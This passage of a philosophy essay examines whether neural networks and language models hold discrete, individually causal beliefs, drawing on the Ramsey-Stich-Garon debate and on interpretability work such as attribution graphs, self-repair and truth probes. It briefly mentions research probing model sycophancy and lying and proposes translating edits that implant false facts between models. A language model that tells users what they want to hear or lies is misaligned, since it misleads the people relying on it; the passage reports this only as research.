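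The four-weight memory partly supports this kind of reply. If we describe the memory by its weights, the facts are distributed, and no weight belongs to just the train or the hotel. If we describe it by its dot products with the keys, each fact has its own number, so the facts are discrete but not distributed. Neither description contains a feature that is both distributed and discrete.

However, both descriptions are of the same memory, in which two representations share their weights and one acts without the other. This contradicts the premise that representations with shared weights cannot act separately. The separation is real even though it shows up only in the second description, just as two musical notes are separable even though a microphone records them as a single wave. On this point, Forster and Saidel's side has the stronger argument.

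Ramsey could answer that the original argument never applied to a memory with such a second description, since it concerned networks in which nobody can isolate the representation of a proposition. But then it would not be enough to point out that a network's facts share its weights. Ramsey and colleagues would have to show, for each network, that no useful second description exists, whereas they had tried to place the burden of proof on critics who suggested a hidden code.

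A more serious difficulty for their critics is that no choice of keys can fully separate all the facts in a memory that has more facts than weights. Even with fewer facts, full separation requires orthogonal keys. The larger memory described earlier, with 10,000 weights and 1,000 facts, has room for orthogonal keys, but its keys are random and mostly not orthogonal. When it answers a question about one fact, that fact contributes 1, and each of the other 999 typically contributes about 0.01, positive or negative. Only about eight of the 999 would be exactly idle.

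Being idle is then a matter of degree. This seems compatible with common sense, by which we assume only that there is usually an answer to what Clouseau inferred his conclusion from. A belief that contributed 1% towards that conclusion would not normally count as one of his reasons for it. But the 999 small contributions add up to about 0.3, and occasionally they reverse the answer. The memory then gives a wrong answer for which no particular fact is responsible, and we have no ready common-sense description of such a case.

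### Where the sum stops working

The table of contributions assumes that the memory holds three particular facts, but the memory's weights alone do not show whether it does. A single fact with the key w/√3 and the value √3 would produce the same four weights. That fact would contribute the whole answer to each of the three cues, and Clouseau would always reason from the same belief. So whether the train fact acted without the hotel fact depends on which way of dividing the weights into facts is right.

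One way to choose between divisions is to look at how the network learned. Egan suggested that a network's standing beliefs may be explainable by what it learned and the connection strengths that resulted. This works perfectly in the small memory, because each fact was learned separately and added its own key. Training a large network also changes the weights step by step, so one could in principle record what each example contributed. But each contribution would depend on everything the network had learned before, and later training could alter the effects of earlier changes.

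The other way is to divide the stored content by how the system uses it. The three keys matter because the rest of the system presents them as cues. If nothing presents w/√3 as a cue, treating the weights as storing one grand fact describes them correctly but doesn't explain how the system answers questions. Use seems the better criterion, although it makes the identity of a stored belief depend partly on what is outside the store.

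Real networks also pass their sums through nonlinear functions. Suppose a unit's output is 0 until its input exceeds 1, and after that equals the excess. If the train fact and the hotel fact each supply 0.6, the output is 0.2, but either fact alone would have produced 0, so there is no natural way to divide the 0.2 between them. But we don't need to divide it to say, in common-sense terms, that Clouseau drew on both beliefs and needed both.

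In a network with many layers, a fact that one layer supplies also changes the cue that the next layer receives, so it can affect which facts later layers supply. A list of direct contributions to the final answer will miss this effect. To find out whether a fact was active, one has to trace its effects through the network or see what happens without it.

### If Clouseau had not known about the train

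Clark proposed the second of these approaches in *Radical Ascent* (1991), his half of a published exchange with Stich. According to Stich, Clark thought that a belief could be identified as the cause of an action without finding any separate part of the network. A belief caused an action if the agent would not have performed the action without it. Someone who sees a car crash dials 999, the British emergency number. They would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but they would have dialled even without believing that cats have fur. So only the first belief caused the call, however thoroughly the two are mixed in memory.

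Stich replied with a case in which Inspector Clouseau reasons from his belief about the train, while his less salient belief about the hotel plays no part. If Clouseau had not known about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Under Clark's test, the belief about the train would then not count as a cause, although by hypothesis it was the only one. Stich stressed that such cases are ordinary, since people often have several beliefs that would support the same conclusion. Alice's two reasons for going to the office are another example.

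The small memory can reproduce this if it is allowed a second try. Clouseau first presents the cue k₁, and only if the answer falls short of 1 does he present k₂. With all three facts stored, the first cue gives 1 and he stops. Subtracting the train fact changes the weights to

w − k₁ = (1, 0, 0, −1)

Without the train fact, the first cue gives 0, so he tries the second, which gives 1, and he still accuses the butler. In the original run, only the train fact led him to the accusation, even though he would have made it without that fact.

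We should add a condition to the test and ask what Clouseau would have concluded without the belief about the train if the belief about the hotel had stayed idle, as it actually did. For a person this looks circular, because it assumes we already know that the hotel belief was idle. It is not circular for a network, because a researcher can record what every part did in the original run, delete the train fact, and run the network again with the second look-up held to its recorded behaviour. The original run had no second look-up, so the answer stays at 0 and the test correctly identifies the train fact as a cause.

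So Stich's objection defeats Clark's test but not a revised version of it. The revised test requires access to the network's internal states, which Clark had hoped to do without, and a way to delete one fact cleanly. Editing and unlearning experiments show how hard such deletion can be in a language model.

Stich quotes Clark as later rejecting the idea that common sense is committed to beliefs being "straightforwardly causally potent". Clark's *Dealing in Futures* says that everyday talk of beliefs might require at most some internal state or states that have effects and somehow support the contents we ascribe. A network easily meets that requirement, since its total state has effects. But if the total state is the only cause, there is no difference between the time Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train and the time he reasoned from his belief about the hotel. Stich complained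 that philosophers on both sides, himself included, had been deciding what ordinary people think about beliefs without empirical evidence.

### Looking at the steps in between

In an earlier response, Clark had proposed a way to tell which belief was at work by examining a network's hidden activations. Calvo Garzon explains it with NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Its designers analysed its hidden activations by pairing the two most similar patterns, replacing them with their average, and repeating this until they had a complete tree. The tree had one large branch for vowels and another for consonants, which contained smaller groups of similar consonants. Clark suggested that a network which stores beliefs might have a similar region of activation for the belief that dogs have fur. If its activations entered that region on the way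 to an answer, one could say that it gave the answer because it held that belief.

Calvo Garzon reports the philosopher Paul Churchland's objection that the groups come from a statistical analysis done after training and that the network has no access to them. The learning procedure adjusts individual weights to reduce error, regardless of which region a pattern falls into. Calvo Garzon adds that averaging discards details that the network's processing preserves.

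Churchland's objection shows that a tree of similar patterns is not enough. It leaves open whether the regions have effects, which we can now test directly by moving the activations from one region to another and checking whether the output changes as expected. The proposal has a different weakness when applied to Network A, where the pattern for a proposition may show only which question the network is answering. The pattern would be much more informative if the proposition were missing from the input and the network had to supply it.

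One stored belief can act while another stays idle when a language model answers a question in two steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer is Austin. The prompt mentions neither Texas nor Austin, so the model has to supply both from its weights in a single pass, before producing any text.

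Lindsey and colleagues used *attribution graphs*, which show how the features active on one prompt affect one another and the output. To build one, they train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, made of features of which only a few are active at a time. They then fix attention to the pattern the real model produced on the prompt. Each feature's input is now a sum, with one term for each earlier feature that affects it and a remainder for whatever the replacement fails to capture. The method thus recovers something like the small memory's list of contributions, one prompt at a time.

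In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, the expected intermediate step. The Texas features combined with features that favour naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. The Dallas features also favoured "Austin" without going through Texas.

To check the intermediate step, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's activity for Texas with activity for California, taken from a similar prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". One would expect this if the Texas features are a real step on the way to the answer, and it meets Churchland's worry about groups that exist only in an analysis.

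The swap also comes close to what individual efficacy requires. The model's weights held the knowledge that Sacramento is the capital of California throughout, but it had no noticeable effect on the answer while the model was working with Texas. When the researchers supplied California instead, the same weights produced Sacramento. The swap changed which stored fact was active and which was idle without changing what the model had stored.

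The graph is good evidence about which intermediate contents mattered to an answer, but weaker evidence about what in the weights made them matter. Its features are temporary activations, and it doesn't identify the weights that hold either fact. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph also leaves out why attention moved the information it did, which may be where the model selected one fact over another. The remainder terms may hide further causes.

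The direct route might reflect only that Dallas and Austin often occur together in text. If so, the answer came partly from a chain of two facts that common sense would recognise as beliefs, and partly from an association that is not a belief about capitals. Common sense allows that a mere association, such as a dislike of butlers, might have swayed Clouseau, but it doesn't treat that as one of his reasons.

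The Dallas example does not quite match Clouseau's case, because its longer route needs two facts together. A closer match would be a question that either of two stored facts could settle. For example, a model could conclude that the Colosseum is in Europe from the fact that it is in Rome or the fact that it is in Italy. An attribution graph could show whether the model used the fact about Rome, the fact about Italy, or both. If it used the one about Rome, the revised form of Clark's test would be to suppress the features for Rome while holding the others at their recorded values.

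### Many small pushes towards one answer

Even the recall of a single fact may have several causes. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied how language models complete factual statements, such as one about which country the Colosseum is in. It describes four mechanisms that add separately to the residual stream. Some attention heads supply information about the subject, whatever the question is. Others supply possible answers to the kind of question asked, whatever the subject is. A third group of heads responds to both the subject and the question, and the feed-forward layers are the fourth mechanism. One mechanism may be too weak to produce the right answer by itself, but their contributions reinforce one another on the right answer.

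Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the heads that respond to the Colosseum add 2 to the score for "Rome", 2 to "Italy" and 1 to "gladiator". The heads that respond to a question about countries add 1 each to "Italy", "France" and "Spain". "Italy" then wins with a score of 3, although the first group alone would leave it tied with "Rome", and the second alone would leave it tied with "France" and "Spain".

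In this example we can identify exactly which contributions were active and how much each one mattered, but none of them is the belief that the Colosseum is in Italy. The first is a bundle of things connected with the Colosseum, and the second is a list of countries that would help answer the same question about any building. The causes are separate and we can tell what each is about, but they don't correspond to the propositions that common sense would cite.

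A defender of beliefs can reply that the belief is the whole combination, which favours Italy when someone asks about the Colosseum's country and stays idle when someone asks about the capital of Texas. This reply is reasonable, and it fits Egan's point that a cause in one science may be an odd assortment in another. But the combinations for the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower share their second part, so a question about the tower's country activates half of the belief about the Colosseum. Whether one belief acted while the other stayed idle then depends on the part that differs between them, the part that responds to the subject.

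### Repair after removal

Stich's objection was a thought experiment about a person who would have found another reason. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in a language model recalling facts. When the researchers removed one attention layer's contribution, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally suppress the leading answer, also suppressed it less when it had less support.

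There are two ways to measure a layer's importance. Its *direct effect* is how much it adds to the answer's score on an ordinary run. Its *total effect* is how much the score drops when someone removes the layer and lets the rest of the model respond. If a layer adds 3 to the score, and later layers make up 2 when it is removed, its direct effect is 3 and its total effect is 1. Clark's original test measures the total effect, so it can miss a cause that has a backup. Holding the later layers at their recorded values when the layer is removed gives the direct effect of 3.

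*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such repair in models of several families and sizes after single attention heads were removed. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes it overshot, and the model favoured its original answer more strongly than before the removal.

Part of the repair came from rescaling rather than from a second reason. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so removing one contribution can make the others count for more. Suppose that two contributions at right angles have lengths 3 and 4. Their sum has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the second contributes 4/5. If someone removes the first, only the second remains, and rescaling raises its contribution to 1, an increase of a quarter with no change in what the model retrieved.

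Backups of this kind are also less of a problem for Clark than they first appear. His test concerns what would have happened without the *belief*, and a single layer or attention head may be only part of what stores it. If two layers each hold a copy of the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy, removing one copy leaves the belief in place, so the answer survives. Applying Clark's test requires removing both. Stich's objection applies only when a *different* fact takes the belief's place, as the hotel did for the train. The self-repair experiments remove components without establishing which facts those components hold, so they cannot show whether the answer survived because of a second copy or a different fact.

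The same question arises for the alternative routes to an answer that Hochman and colleagues found in 2026, though they could not tell whether the models ever used them. A route that could produce an answer is like Clouseau's unused knowledge of the hotel. Finding such a route shows what would have happened in other circumstances, but only the original run can show which route the model took.

Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 decomposition of a small language model applies a similar standard to the weights. It requires that idle pieces be removable in any combination, which matters for Clouseau's case because two pieces may back each other up. Removing either one would leave the answer unchanged, but removing both would change it, so the method cannot count both as idle. Only a small share of the pieces mattered at a typical token, which suggests that most of what the model had stored was idle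 at any one time. But the model did not fully meet the requirement, so some pieces counted as idle may have been active, or ready to become active once others were removed.

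## Whether systems with the same belief have an internal state in common

Clouseau's case concerns one mind. Ramsey and colleagues also made an argument, which they credited to a suggestion by Fodor, about what different minds share. If Henry and Alice both believe that dogs have fur, then according to common sense they are alike in a way that helps explain what they say and do. Psychologists who model memory as a semantic network make a similar assumption. They expect that someone who hears that the policeman arrested the hippie will remember it with a certain probability, and they apply this rule to people who differ in many other ways.

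Such rules need projectable predicates, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that not every predicate is projectable. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald anyone examines before that date is both green and grue, but this is no reason to expect emeralds first examined later to be blue. Shea (2003) points out in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that joining two projectable predicates with "or" need not produce another projectable predicate.

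Ramsey and colleagues concluded that, in connectionist terms, networks storing "dogs have fur" are just a "chaotically disjunctive set". Networks A and B both store it, and training on a few more or fewer propositions would produce another network that differs from A and B as much as they differ from each other.

This argument is independent of the one about Clouseau. Suppose everyone had a four-weight memory, but each person's memory used different keys. Each person could use one fact while another fact stayed idle, but two people who knew the same fact might have weights with nothing obvious in common.

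The argument is weak where it infers that the networks have no feature in common because their weights differ. Two containers of gas can have the same temperature even though their molecules move differently. Egan likewise notes that everyday kinds such as tables and chairs need no counterpart in a lower-level science. The argument therefore needs evidence that no useful higher-level description of the networks exists.

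### Smolensky's search for a common property

Smolensky had already said in 1988 that one can describe the same network at several levels. In a 1995 reply, *On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology*, he looked for a semantically interpretable property of the weights that networks with the same belief share. Stich and the philosopher Ted Warfield answered him and Clark together that year.

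The four-weight memory has a simple property of the kind Smolensky was after. Count any positive answer as "yes". The memory then answers "yes" to the question with key k whenever

w · k > 0

For the key ½(1, 1, 1, 1), the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, −1, 9) both qualify, although they are very different. The qualifying weights fill half of the space of possible weights, on one side of a flat boundary. If two memories qualify, so does the memory whose weights are the average of theirs. The set is orderly, and one can describe it in purely connectionist terms.

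A defender of the 1990 argument has two good replies. First, the condition assumes that all the memories use the same key for the same question. Networks A and B did use the same input codes, but two people's brains may not. Second, w · k is the memory's output, so the condition only repeats that the memory answers "yes".

### Networks with the same answers and different insides

Networks with hidden units can have more in common than their answers. The three networks below each have two hidden units and classify animals as having fur or not. The table gives the hidden activations for each animal and the weights from the hidden units to the output.

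| Network | Dogs | Cats | Fish | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (5, 0) | (5, 5) | (−5, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Q | (3, 4) | (−1, 7) | (−3, −4) | (0.12, 0.16) |
| R | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (−5, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |

All three networks give 1 ("yes") for dogs and cats and −1 ("no") for fish. P and Q have no numbers in common at corresponding places. But if one plots the activations as points on paper, rotating P's points by about 53 degrees produces Q's. In both networks, the distance from dogs to cats is 5, from dogs to fish 10, and from cats to fish about 11.2. R's points form a different triangle, in which cats are equally far from dogs and fish.

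We can predict more from this shared arrangement than from the answers about fur. We can add to each network a second output for whether the animal suckles its young, start its weights at zero, and train it once on dogs. A full-size correction sets the new weights to the dog pattern divided by 25, so the answer for dogs becomes 1. P and Q now also give 1 for cats, without any training on cats, while R gives 0. This difference could not have been predicted from the answers about fur, and a predicate is projectable because it supports predictions of this kind.

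Another test is to interfere with the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the theory of causal abstraction to explain what it takes for a system to implement a computation. Roughly, a higher-level description of a system is correct if making the changes it describes has the effects it predicts. Replacing the dog pattern with the fish pattern changes the answer about fur from 1 to −1 in both P and Q. The description "replace dog with fish" covers both replacements, even though the numbers put into P differ from those put into Q.

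But in these small networks, the arrangement that P and Q share, which does predict something new, is not specific to the belief. It concerns dogs, cats and fish in general, and P and Q would still share it if someone reversed the output weights in Q, so that Q denied that dogs have fur. The property that is specific to the belief is a positive dot product between the output weights and the dog pattern. R has this property too, but it again means only that the network answers "yes", so it predicts nothing new.

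### Measuring likeness by distances

In 1992, Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore asked how anyone could compare the representations of two networks with different numbers of units. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing distances, as in the triangles above. Their method has three steps.

1. Give both networks the same inputs and record the hidden activations for each.
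2. In each network, compute the distance between the patterns for every pair of inputs.
3. Compute the correlation between the two lists of distances.

The correlation is exactly 1 for P and Q and about 0.34 for P and R. The method doesn't match units in one network with units in the other, so the networks can have different numbers of units.

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with three hidden units to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four different codes and trained five networks on each code, starting from different random weights. The samples gave 196,251 pairwise distances to compare across networks. Networks trained on the same code had correlations above 0.87. For three of the codes, the correlations between networks trained on different codes were also above 0.8.

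That second figure is less impressive than it looks, because these three codes were already similar. Two of them had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The fourth code, which just numbered the samples, was almost uncorrelated with the others, and networks trained on it agreed somewhat less with the other networks.

Shea describes a larger version that Laakso and Cottrell published in 2000, using networks with between 1 and 10 hidden units. The networks arranged the samples in much the same way unless they had fewer than three hidden units. This is good evidence against the idea that networks with different weights need have nothing in common. However, Shea also cites work by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task arrived at quite different arrangements. Townsend (2023) extended the method and found that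 the relations between categories of faces can vary from one network to another.

Shea's own proposal comes closer to a direct answer to Ramsey and colleagues. He argues that clusters of nearby activation patterns carry the content in these networks. A description of a network's clusters need not mention its weights, and the same description can apply to other networks that classify the same inputs. It also helps explain how a network classifies samples it has never seen, since these fall into the existing clusters. So clusters are a plausible example of the projectable feature that Ramsey and colleagues said was missing. But they stand for properties such as being red or being a vowel, and Shea says his theory does not extend to conceptual representation.

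A high similarity score also doesn't show how a network works. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that researchers can draw wrong conclusions about mechanisms from similar geometry. Researchers haven't agreed on a single measure of similarity, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as full of competing methods.

Calvo Garzon raised a further problem in 2003 for using distance comparisons to compare beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two people know very different things about their grandmothers, so their patterns for "grandmother" will stand in different relations to everything else. A vet and a small child can both believe that dogs have fur, although the vet's concept of a dog has far richer connections. If sharing a belief required the same overall arrangement, hardly any two people would share one. Shea avoids this problem by using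 the arrangement only to pick out the clusters, not as part of their meaning. On his view, a high score is strong evidence that two networks represent the same things, but they may do so even if the score is low.

### Truth directions within one language model

Language models offer another candidate for a common state. A truth probe, like those Slocum and colleagues used on implanted facts, is trained to find a direction d such that d · x tends to be higher when the activation vector x comes from a true statement than from a false one. If every model had such a direction, part of believing a statement might be having its activation vector fall on the "true" side.

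It is unclear how general these directions are, even within one model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examined whether all language models represent truth in this way. It found that simple probes are sufficient where a model represents truth distinctly, and attributed inconsistent results to the models rather than the probes.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not work on those five types. A probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28, where 0.5 is chance, so it tended to rank statements in the wrong order. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. The model therefore has at least one direction that works generally,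 but a probe trained on a narrow set of statements may find a different one.

Some apparent truth directions may partly track wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes from a 2023 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark by comparing them with classifiers that used only the words. In one test, both were trained on statements that one number is larger than another, then tested on statements that one number is smaller. The wording-only classifier got every answer wrong, as expected if it had learned which order of numbers goes with "true", since that order reverses. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, while the probe was right 7% of the time in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 55% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter version. In the smaller model, the supposed truth direction behaved almost like a direction for the order of the numbers. In some other tests, the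 probes did much better than wording alone.

### Carrying a truth direction to another model

Moving a direction from one model to another is harder, because the models' activations have different coordinates. P's output weights, (0.2, 0), work as a probe for having fur. Applied to Q's patterns, they give 0.6 for dogs, −0.2 for cats and −0.6 for fish, so the sign is wrong for cats. Rotating the weights by 53 degrees first makes all three signs correct. For real models, researchers have to estimate the equivalent of this rotation, usually from the activations that both models produce on the same texts.

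*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that a probe does not necessarily transfer better when this map matches the two models better overall. One possible reason is that an overall score averages over thousands of dimensions, so a map can score well and still be wrong about the single direction a probe uses.

Transfer is easier to explain between related models. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scored the attention heads of a base model for how well they track truthfulness, then used the scores in models made from that model by further training. For example, it applied scores from Vicuna-7B, a text model, to two descendants that also process images. The paper describes the truthful heads as inherited.

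Shared inheritance can be enough to make a group of things a real kind. Shea borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan: all printed versions of Magna Carta resemble one another because they descend from the same original. Two descendants of Vicuna share a truthful head for the same reason. This gives little reason to expect the same state in different people, because they learn that dogs have fur on separate occasions and their brains are not copies of one another. Evidence about people would have to come from systems that learned separately.

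### From truth in general to one belief

Even if all models shared a truth direction, that would not be a shared belief that dogs have fur, because the direction would mark "dogs have fur" and "Paris is in France" alike. A shared arrangement of concepts is not enough either, since two models can represent dogs and fur in the same way and disagree about whether dogs have fur. Combining the two comes closer, since one could then say that both models produce corresponding patterns for "dogs have fur" and that both patterns lie on the "true" side. But these patterns are activations that occur only while a model processes the sentence, whereas a standing belief persists the rest of the time.

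A more direct test would be to take one of the rank-one model edits that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts and translate it into a separately trained model, using a map fitted only to unrelated texts. If the second model then said that cakes bake at 450°F, used that temperature when writing code for an oven, and kept its other answers, that would be evidence that the models have a common state for this belief, because the edit would have transferred the belief's consequences as well as the answer. If the translation failed even between models with very similar geometry, "believes that cakes bake at 450°F" might still describe models that behave alike, but the case for a common internal state would be much weaker.

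## Whether having beliefs requires separate internal parts

Translating an edit from one model to another would test for a shared belief only if having a belief depends on having a particular internal state. Ramsey and colleagues thought that common sense assumes this. Several philosophers have replied that it doesn't, and that the 1990 argument therefore fails however networks store information. Their replies differ in how much of the ordinary picture of belief they keep. One way to compare them is by how they treat the cases of Alice, who had two reasons for going to her office, and Clouseau, who had two reasons for thinking that the butler was lying.

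### Causes of an unspecified kind

Egan keeps the most of the commonsense view of belief. On her "minimalist" reading, people take beliefs to be internal states that have contents and cause behaviour, but have no view about how a brain or a program realises them. One of the generalisations she lists is that someone who believes p, and comes to believe that if p then q, will normally come to believe q. This describes the contents, causes and effects of beliefs, but not how they are realised.

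Her evidence is what people seem to assume in practice. Children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven, and psychologists have found no sign that they also think a cause must be a separate part. Adults largely agree about who believes what, though most have no idea what beliefs are made of. Someone who thought beliefs were made of "soulstuff" could predict their neighbours' behaviour as well as anyone else.

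Egan compared beliefs with the sickle-cell gene to defend the claim that beliefs are causes. The comparison also applies to whether beliefs are separate. Beliefs could be discrete in everyday psychology without being discrete in a theory of networks.

Egan's view differs from behaviourism because it requires one thing of believers beyond their behaviour, that no outside agent controls their bodies. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and speech organs by remote control. The robot has no beliefs of its own, or at least its behaviour doesn't come from them. She draws the condition from cases like this.

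Freedom from outside control is a very weak condition. Millière and Buckner describe Blockhead, an imaginary machine that Ned Block proposed in 1981, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Nobody controls it from outside, but if Clouseau worked this way, nothing would make it true that he had reasoned from his belief about the train and not from his belief about the hotel. Egan could exclude such a system because she also requires internal states with the causes and effects that common sense gives to beliefs, but that requirement goes beyond freedom from outside control.

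Alice's case shows roughly how much more. Egan accepts that Alice might have gone because of one of her two wishes and not the other. If these wishes are internal causes, something inside Alice must differ depending on which one she acted on. The truth of people's statements can depend on this difference even if they have no opinion about it. A child who says that the left-hand switch turned on the lamp has no theory of wiring, but is wrong if that switch isn't connected to anything.

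The minimal reading therefore requires a difference in what happens inside the system, but not a separate place to store each belief. The four-weight memory meets this requirement because different cues retrieve different facts from the same weights. The minimal reading seems a fair estimate of what common sense requires. On this reading, Ramsey and colleagues have an argument against some possible memories, but not against shared storage as such.

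### Patterns and purposes

Daniel Dennett holds that beliefs are patterns in people's behaviour, not items inside them that produce it. On this view, a belief is like a bus's centre of gravity, which an engineer can use to predict when the bus will tip over but which is not one of its parts. Stich acknowledged that, on the sort of account Dennett often seemed to endorse, no discovery about the mechanisms behind behaviour could show that people lack beliefs, as long as they kept behaving in the right way.

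The problem is that Alice behaves the same way whichever wish moves her. Extending the pattern to include what she would have done in other circumstances doesn't help much. If she had learned that the e-mail was down, she would still have gone to see her assistant, and if she had learned that the assistant was away, she would still have gone to send e-mail. Perhaps she would give one reason if asked, but people can be wrong about their own reasons. Dennett could reply that in such cases there is often no fact about which wish was responsible. That reply is consistent, but it gives up individual efficacy instead of explaining it.

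Egan objects that a non-causal view also misdescribes how people talk. In "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health", the word "because" seems to mean the same thing as in "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". Social psychologists find that people treat beliefs and desires as causes when they explain behaviour.

Scott Sehon also rejected the causal reading. His dissertation, *Action Explanation and the Nature of Mental States* (1994), argues that ordinary explanations of action are teleological, meaning that they give the action's goal. It also denies that everyday psychology is an early attempt at a scientific theory of the mind. Sehon can therefore accept that a network has no separate causes to identify with beliefs, without conceding that common sense requires them.

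Purposes do distinguish the two versions of Alice, since she went either to send e-mail or to see her assistant. But she had both goals, so something must make it true that she went for one and not the other. The obvious candidate is that one of the goals caused her to go. Clouseau's case is harder still, because he had no goal in concluding that the butler was lying. An account based on goals would need a further part to cover the grounds for his conclusion.

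A position between Sehon's and his opponents' is also possible. In *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Stoutland replied to Sehon's later work that many everyday explanations are causal, but in a different sense from explanations in physical science. On such a view, the "because" in Alice's story could be causal without matching a mechanism. Its defenders would still have to explain what makes her two reasons different.

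### What belief reports reveal about machinery

Bogdan denies that anyone has shown that common sense requires a separate internal part for each belief. He adds that parts for whole beliefs wouldn't be enough. A belief's content depends on the concepts in it, so an explanation of how contents have effects would need parts for the concepts too.

The philosopher Martin Davies thought common sense requires separate internal parts for concepts. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are both bachelors can conclude that each is unmarried. According to Davies, we assume that both inferences depend on a single internal state, which underlies the person's grasp of the concept of a bachelor. Smolensky had admitted that distributed networks lack such states. In the networks he described, the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar are similar but share no identical part that stands for coffee.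 Davies concluded that if our minds are networks like these, we have no beliefs, and that we could rule this out in advance only by accepting behaviourism.

Egan replied that common sense requires only a shared ability, and that the requirement of a single internal state comes from the theory that the mind is a computer working on symbols. She suggested that philosophers were so used to this theory that they had trouble separating it from common sense.

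Bogdan's best evidence is that belief reports depend little on the believer's inner workings. "David believes the sand is hot" can be true whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, and whatever language he speaks, if any. We can say that a woman sees the boat or that she sees that the boat is approaching, but nobody supposes that she has one visual system for objects and another for facts. The grammar of a report is therefore a poor guide to the internal mechanisms behind what it describes.

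This is convincing about grammar, but Clouseau's case depends instead on the idea that he reached his conclusion by one route and not another. Bogdan suggests that the causal roles common sense assigns to beliefs may not be meant to describe actual paths in the mind. To predict that David will keep off the hot sand, Bogdan needs only some connection between David's belief and his behaviour.

That may be right for predictions, but people also ask what led to an outcome they already know. Suppose an employer turns down an applicant who arrived late and whose religion she dislikes. Either reason alone would have led her to reject him, and whether she discriminated against him depends on which of them did. A view on which such questions have no answer departs further from common sense than Bogdan seems to intend.

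### Stored sentences and dispositions

Jerry Fodor thought that the mind contains separate items for beliefs. In Egan's example, to believe that Clinton is a Democrat is to stand in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. This "language of thought" hypothesis can explain Clouseau's case easily: his mind retrieves the sentence about the train and applies a rule to it, without using the sentence about the hotel.

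Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also defend the view that beliefs are stored representations. Their account of inference, which Millière and Buckner summarise, shows part of the view's appeal. In a "bare inferential transition", the mind applies a logical rule to inputs structured like sentences, and the rule works the same way whatever the inputs are about. Clouseau might infer "The butler is lying" from "If the train isn't running, the butler is lying" and "The train isn't running". The inference uses only those two inputs, so it is clear which beliefs he used.

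However, this is a reason to want separate representations during an inference, not in storage. A memory could hold the facts about the train and the hotel in the same weights and produce a separate representation of whichever one a cue retrieves. Ramsey and colleagues seemed to expect one kind of state to serve as both the standing belief and the occurrent one. Egan saw no reason to require this. The stored-sentence view doesn't meet this requirement either, since it treats most standing beliefs as dispositions.

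Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief consists entirely of dispositions. On his account, a person believes something if they match, closely enough, the profile that people associate with believing it. The profile includes what the person would do, say and infer, and how they would feel, such as being surprised if the belief turned out to be false. A stored sentence might explain why someone matches the profile, but having that sentence is not the same as believing it.

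Ramsey and colleagues objected to treating beliefs as dispositions, arguing that one disposition could not be active while another was idle. This is not true of dispositions in general. A sugar cube is both soluble and flammable, and both dispositions rest on the same molecules. When the cube dissolves in water, its flammability plays no part.

Clouseau is a harder case, because his two beliefs dispose him to make the same accusation in response to the same story. A dispositional account has to distinguish them by something that happens between the story and the accusation, such as the thought of the train crossing his mind. Schwitzgebel's profile includes thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour, so it can describe a Clouseau who reasons consciously. If the inference was unconscious, the account also needs a theory of what was going on inside him.

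The two sides can interpret edited language models differently. After Hase and colleagues edited a model, it gave each new answer but almost none of the others that should have followed from it. If beliefs are stored items, one can say that the model acquired each new belief but failed to use it. By Schwitzgebel's standard, the model hardly had the belief at all, because it lacked most of the dispositional profile.

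Deeb and Roger's unlearning experiments are the opposite case. Models stopped giving certain facts, but those facts came back when the researchers retrained the models on other facts. The missing facts were apparently still stored, though most of the dispositions had gone. Schwitzgebel's view seems to fit common sense about the edit, and the storage view seems to fit it about the unlearning, since we say that a person who can't quite recall a name still knows it. So neither view fits everything people say about belief.

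### If common sense is wrong about belief

Suppose that these replies all fail, and that common sense does require something human memory lacks. In 1990 Stich and his co-authors concluded that there would then be no beliefs. A year later, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich argued that this doesn't follow.

Inferring "there are no beliefs" from "common sense is badly wrong about beliefs" requires a theory of reference, which explains how a word comes to stand for something. According to a simple description theory, a term stands for whatever fits all or nearly all of what people say about it, and for nothing if nothing fits. Stich thought this made eliminativism too easy to establish. If a few mistakes are enough to leave a term standing for nothing, then probably nothing that current science describes exists, since every theory we now accept is likely to contain some mistakes.

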